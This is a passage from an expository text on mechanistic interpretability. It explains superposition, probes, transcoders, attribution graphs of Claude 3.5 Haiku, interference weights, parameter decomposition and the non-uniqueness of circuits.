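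With the squared loss, the network again computed half the functions and ignored the rest. With each of five higher powers of the error, from 2.5 to 8, it computed all 100 functions about equally well. In the network trained with the fourth power, each function uses five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron takes part in ten to twelve functions. A positive input activates its function's set of neurons, and the output weights approximately reverse the input weights to recover which function the input belongs to.

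One test of this was to move the activity caused by one input onto the neurons of another. For every pair of functions with equally large sets of neurons, the second function's output became the strongest. A simplified network, with the same sets of neurons but only three adjustable numbers for all its weights, had a loss just 1.13 times that of the trained network. The obvious solution's loss was 28 times as high.

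This is good evidence that the network shares neurons in the way the paper describes. But the advantage is in fourth-power loss, and the reported numbers imply that the shared code is worse by squared error. When one input is 1 and the others are 0, the correct output is about 0.81, which is a squared error of 0.04. The other 99 outputs should be zero, but each picks up a small false value. The input and output weights together act roughly like a projection from 100 dimensions onto 50, multiplied by 1.62 so that the correct output is 0.81. The squares of the false values then add up to about 0.66. The total squared error is about 0.7, compared with an average of 0.5 if the network computes half the functions perfectly and ignores the others.

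The network therefore replaces a few large errors with many small ones. This could help in a deeper network, where the next layer can remove small errors but can't recover a function that the previous layer didn't compute. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not test deeper networks. They found errors spread almost as evenly in a network ten times larger, but did not check whether it used the same kind of code. Gibson (2026), in *Neural networks learn Bloom filters*, found a similar code in a small network that only had to identify which inputs were active, but did not fully explain how it worked. Language models are trained with neither a squared nor a fourth-power loss, so it is unclear which of these results applies better to them.

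### Random layers already compute ANDs

A layer can make ANDs of features readable without training. Suppose each neuron has a random weight of 1 or −1 for every feature and applies a ReLU to the weighted sum. The neurons fall into four groups of about equal size according to their weights for French and dogs. In the table, "+ −" means a weight of 1 for French and −1 for dogs.

| Active features | + + | − − | + − | − + | (same signs − opposite signs) / 2 |
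|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column adds the groups whose weights have the same sign, subtracts the groups whose weights have opposite signs, and halves the result. If the text doesn't mention a dog, the sign of the dog weight has no effect, so the two sums cancel. Whether the weights' signs agree matters only when both features are active.

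Other active features add noise, but it mostly averages out over many neurons. Hänni and colleagues prove that with normally distributed random weights, the error of such readouts shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, apart from logarithmic factors, where m is the number of neurons. The same neurons work for every pair because each pair divides them into different groups.

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a layer to compute all pairwise ANDs, and it learned something much closer to this than to the sparse construction. The network had 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, three of them active at a time. Each neuron's weights took two values, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the others, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which value. The readout combined the same four groups of neurons as in the table. Every neuron contributed to every AND, even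 when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own. With ten or more active inputs, training sometimes left the first layer at its random starting weights and adjusted only the readout.

The set-up made this solution easy because it gave the network a separate trained readout for every pair. A probe is also a readout trained for one combination, so it can detect "in French and mentions a dog" in a layer that never learned to compute it, even if nothing later in the model uses the combination.

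The same applies to XOR, which is true when exactly one of two features is present, because it equals French + dog − 2 × AND. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) reports that probes could read XORs of seemingly unrelated features from language models. A model is unlikely to have learned all of these XORs for a purpose, since the number of possible XORs grows exponentially with the number of features if each can involve more than two. One explanation Marks considers is that the XORs become readable by accident. Hänni and colleagues suggest that their result on random networks could account for this, and warn that some features found by sparse autoencoders may also be unused by the model.

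One useful control is to replace a layer's weights with random ones, keep its inputs, and retrain the probe. If the probe does just as well, its success on the real layer is no evidence that the model learned the AND. The model could still use the AND, because later layers may have learned to use a combination that was available by accident. Success with only a few training examples would be better evidence of a learned feature, because a probe has to learn from data how to combine thousands of neurons, whereas the proof constructs its readout from the layer's weights. To find out whether the model uses the AND, a researcher would have to change its value while keeping the values for French and dogs fixed, and see whether the output changes.

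## What circuit tracing recovers

A probe can show that an AND is readable in a layer, but not that anything in the model depends on it. Circuit tracing starts with one output of the model and works backwards to the values that contributed to it. The MLP layers make this difficult. Their neurons apply a nonlinear function to a mixture of many features, so the effect of one feature on another depends on everything else that is active. An SAE doesn't help because it describes the activations before and after a layer, but not the computation in between.

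### A layer rebuilt from sparse latents

A transcoder is a sparse model of that computation. It has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input:

MLP(h) ≈ D · ReLU(Uh + b) + c

The symbols mean the same as in an SAE, and training again keeps most latents at zero. With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, the influence of latent i on latent j in a later layer becomes a simple product. Shi and colleagues give the part that passes directly through the residual stream as

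z_i × ⟨D_i, u_j⟩

where z_i is the first latent's value, D_i is the direction it writes, and u_j is the direction along which the second latent reads. Only z_i depends on the input. If a latent for French has the value 2 and the inner product is 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the later latent's input.

A traced circuit describes the real model only as far as the transcoders imitate it, and the evidence on how well they do so is mixed. According to Shi and colleagues, Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) found transcoders at least as good as SAEs in GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, whereas the Gemma Scope team found them worse in all six layers of Gemma 2 2B that it compared. Differences in tuning may explain the disagreement.

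*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This removes a lot of repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained one layer at a time produced a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version collapsed into latents in the first layer. However, in the per-layer graph the Copenhagen latents also activate a Denmark latent, and the two groups then strengthen each other. If the model itself works this way, the shorter graph misrepresents it by leaving this interaction out.

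### From latents to a graph

Running a model on transcoder outputs alone changes its predictions. Ameisen and colleagues trained 10 million cross-layer latents for an 18-layer research model. When they ran the model on the transcoder's outputs, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The original model had got all of these prompts right, with less than 80 per cent confidence.

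To study a single prompt, circuit tracing adds back whatever the transcoders miss at each token and layer, using corrections called error nodes. It also freezes the attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the numbers by which the normalisation steps divide. The result reproduces the model's output exactly because the error nodes are defined to make up any difference, so the match isn't evidence for the method.

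The nodes of the attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active latents at each token, the error nodes and the likely outputs. An edge's strength is its source node's value times a weight, and the strengths of the edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold. Error nodes have no incoming edges because their causes are unknown. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so pruning keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

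### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

One of the clearest published graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The graph begins with latents that represent each number in several ways, including its last digit and its approximate size. Of the three parallel paths that follow, one computes the last digit of the sum, and the other two estimate the sum's size with different precision. These paths lead to latents for "ends in 5" and "about 92", and 95 is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

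The last-digit path contains an intermediate step, which Ameisen and colleagues call a lookup table. One lookup latent is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. No latent could skip this step and detect directly that two digits add up to 15. Let p(x, y) be a latent's input before the threshold when the last digits are x and y. Because p is a contribution from x plus a contribution from y,

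p(6, 9) + p(7, 8) = p(6, 8) + p(7, 9)

If a latent is active for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The latent would then also be active for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, neither of which equals 15. A lookup latent avoids this by computing an AND, like the single neuron in the previous section. Later latents can combine several ANDs.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by changing groups of latents inside the real model. Setting the latents for the final 6 to the negative of their normal values suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the size estimates mostly intact. Haiku then gave 98 with high confidence, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. They warn against reading too much into the 98, because suppressing the 9 instead gave 91, while the last digit of 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

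*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Arora and colleagues later traced through neurons. Replacing the Texas latents with California latents, found with a similar question about Oakland, changed Haiku's answer from Austin to Sacramento. The step from a state to its capital therefore works with state latents from another prompt. Some replacements that weren't US states also worked, but only with a larger change.

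Not every successful intervention confirms the graph. Lindsey and colleagues change a latent over a range of layers and otherwise hold the MLP outputs in that range fixed, so some of the latent's effects on other latents match the graph automatically. They therefore consider changes in the model's answer the best evidence. The interventions are also coarse, because they usually change several latents together and use the range of layers with the largest effect. In a broader comparison between the error-corrected replacement and the real 18-layer model, a change had similar effects in both one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

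### How much a graph explains

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt through latents. Suppose the output gets 80 per cent of its input from one latent and the rest from an error node. If that latent gets 75 per cent of its input from a token and the rest from another error node, the score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

For one example prompt in the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.37 with per-layer transcoders and 0.61 with cross-layer ones, using 10 million latents in both cases. The completeness score, which gives partial credit for steps that the latents explain, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. Shorter paths could account for most of the gain in the first score. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. If a fifth of the influence at every step came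 from error nodes, 44 per cent of the influence would avoid them over 3.7 steps and 60 per cent over 2.3. The higher score is therefore only weak evidence that cross-layer latents explain each step better.

Error nodes sometimes hide the most important part of a computation. Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what triggered the refusal. Frozen attention causes a different failure. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it also followed "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this using older methods for tracing attention heads.

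Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, and their published examples come from the successes. Other researchers can now draw such graphs for models with public weights, using the library in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

### Twelve ways to say "during"

If a graph's latents were reusable variables, the same ones would appear whenever the model takes the same step. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. In larger transcoders, latents were active on fewer of the prompts, as one would expect from the splitting seen in SAEs.

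In published diagrams, the boxes with labels such as "Texas" are groups of latents that researchers assembled by hand. Boxes with the same label in two graphs can contain different latents. Haiku may have a single variable for outputting "during" that the transcoder has split, or several that a person would merge. One could test this by switching off the "during" latents active on one prompt and switching on those active on another. If the model still outputs "during" with the same probability, the differences between the latents don't matter for that step.

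### Connections that serve no purpose

The products ⟨D_i, u_j⟩ don't depend on the prompt, so in principle they could describe a circuit valid on all inputs. But when Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest products for a latent that promotes names of games, many of the connections made no sense.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, attribute such connections to superposition. Take the three features that lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and suppose a circuit only has to pass each of them on unchanged. It needs a weight of 1 from each feature to itself and 0 everywhere else. The weights it gets are the inner products of the directions:

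| From | To French | To dogs | To poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dogs | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Poems | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The six weights of −0.5 are interference weights. They affect what the network computes, but they exist only because the directions overlap.

Olah and colleagues studied interference weights in the toy autoencoder from 2022, with 100 features in 20 dimensions and each feature active 2 per cent of the time. The matrix WᵀW holds 10,000 weights between features, but the intended circuit needs only 100. If all the feature directions have length one, the Welch bound implies that the other 9,900 weights have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2. To distinguish useful weights from interference, the researchers removed one weight at a time and checked whether the loss rose. They also trained a second network from a different random seed. The useful weights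 were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

Here the useful weights are mostly larger, so a threshold on size would separate most of them from the interference weights. A second toy model had to multiply its 128 features by a sparse random matrix while storing them in 16 dimensions. Some of its useful weights were small and overlapped in size with the interference weights. The same overlap had appeared in a one-layer language model, for a latent that detects base64 text. But the second toy model showed the overlap only before training had fully converged, and Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat all these results with low confidence.

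Removing weights one at a time is impractical in a large model, since 10 million latents form 100 trillion ordered pairs. As a shortcut, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each weight by

E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

where a_i and a_j are the values of the two latents and E is the average over many inputs. The ratio is zero if the latents are never active together. Many more of the game latent's strongest connections then made sense. The drawback is that a latent that always silences another is never active at the same time as it, so this formula deletes the connection. Such connections can matter. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which latents for familiar names suppress, and a failure in this mechanism can contribute to made-up answers.

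A graph for one prompt avoids most of the problem. In Haiku, only about 235 of 30 million latents are active at a typical token, and connections from the others contribute nothing. Any interference among the active ones did affect the model on that prompt, so it belongs in the graph. Restricting the latents to one task also helps. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the latents that were active on at least ten of 10,000 addition problems, most of the prompt-independent connections between them made sense. For example, latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed latents for numbers ending in 5. These lookup latents are better candidates for reusable parts than the latents for "during", although the evidence covers only addition.

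### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition divides the model's own weight matrices into parts, so it doesn't need a separate network that imitates the layers. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a version in the study that introduced compressed computation, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper. The latest version, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, approximates each matrix by a sum

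W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Component c measures the activation along one direction, V_c, and writes the result along another, U_c. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so the components can represent features in superposition.

A second network estimates how important each component is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1, and training pushes these estimates down. A component with importance 0 should make no difference, so training multiplies it by numbers between 0 and 1 and penalises any change in the model's output. Some of these numbers are random, and an optimiser picks others to change the output as much as possible.

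This is stricter than removing all the unimportant components at once. Suppose one component raises the score of the word "le" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both could appear unimportant under the weaker test. Removing only one changes the score by 5, so both count as important under the stricter test.

The stricter test should also discourage splitting. Suppose a matrix contains one operation that detects French, and a decomposition cuts it into a half for recipes and a half for news. A transcoder latent for French news can stay inactive on recipes, but a component has no threshold and responds to any French text, so removing the news half would also weaken the detection of French in recipes. Both halves would count as important on every French text, so splitting the operation would incur a larger penalty than leaving it whole. Consistent with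 this, Shi and colleagues report that the number of components in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available varied eightfold, whereas the number of live transcoder latents grew with dictionary size.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their main decomposition has 9,972 live components, more than in the comparison runs that Shi and colleagues describe. About 205 of them have some importance at a typical token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts left in. The last column gives the point in its original training at which the model had the same loss.

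| Weights left in | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original matrices | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant components scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The components that the method selects for each token leave out much of what the model learned. A larger problem is that components marked as unimportant can still severely disrupt the output in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for such combinations and measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. They think complete robustness to such searches would not necessarily be desirable, but the method is far from achieving it.

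The method also applies to attention, which attribution graphs leave unexplained. Many components span several heads. In one example, two components in the attention weights together detect "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is".

Components are parts of the weights, so they stay the same on every prompt, and only their importance changes. But a component may not have the same function on every prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some components took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activation pointed along V_c or in the opposite direction. This resembles the neuron that is positive for French and negative for dogs. The method also relies on computations being active at different times. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* predicts that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if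 the model used all of them at every token.

Olah and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether a network's weights are a sum of separate mechanisms. Suppose a later weight of 2 doubles the value of the French-and-dogs neuron, and so doubles both features. If doubling French and doubling dogs were separate mechanisms that each contributed a weight of 2, the total would be 4, but the actual weight is 2. One can treat the shared weight as a single component here, but when directions overlap only partly, the mechanisms share only part of their weights and there may be no natural way to divide them.

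### Training with few connections

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers avoid the problem of dividing up a trained network, because a person can follow each neuron's few connections directly. To find the circuit for a task, the researchers remove everything the task doesn't need. Larger models improve the trade-off between sparse weights and capability, but for now the method is more useful for studying how small models work than for building competitive ones.

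The neurons and their connections are the same on every prompt, as in any network. But pruning can misrepresent the model, as the LessWrong replication argues, and even when it doesn't, it shows only what a neuron does in one task. A good test of reuse would be to change the value of a neuron that appears in the circuits for two tasks and check whether both outputs change as the neuron's description predicts.

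### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may pass every test. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that, in small networks, different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour equally well, and one circuit can have several valid interpretations.

Redundancy is one reason several circuits can explain the same answer. Suppose three identical neurons each output 1 on French text, and the model answers "yes" if their sum is at least 1. On French text, any one neuron is enough, as is any pair or all three, so seven circuits reproduce the answer. Preferring the smallest still leaves three, and the model's behaviour gives no basis for choosing among them.

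Li and colleagues found something similar in the attention heads of a real language model, Pythia-410M. They repeated their search for heads with different random orders of the letters B and C. Each search selected about seven heads, and switching them off removed about 87 per cent of the effect of the letter counts. But the two least similar sets shared only five of the nine heads that appeared in either.

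An explanation of a single behaviour can be useful without being unique. Someone who wants to predict or change the model's answer could use any circuit that gives correct predictions. Uniqueness matters more when the question is what the model reuses across tasks. If one study picks the first of the three French neurons for translation and another picks the second for naming the language, the circuits will seem to have nothing in common, although all three neurons take part in both tasks.

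A second reply is to set stricter criteria for circuits, such as Bushnaq and colleagues' rule, which excludes circuits that work only because two omitted parts cancel. The rule can't distinguish between exact copies, because any one French neuron keeps the answer at "yes", whatever happens to the other two. Removing each neuron in turn wouldn't help either, because the other two would compensate. Setting all three to zero together would show that the model needs the group, and doing this in both tasks would show whether the tasks share it. That experiment requires knowing which neurons belong together, information that a search for the smallest circuit discards.
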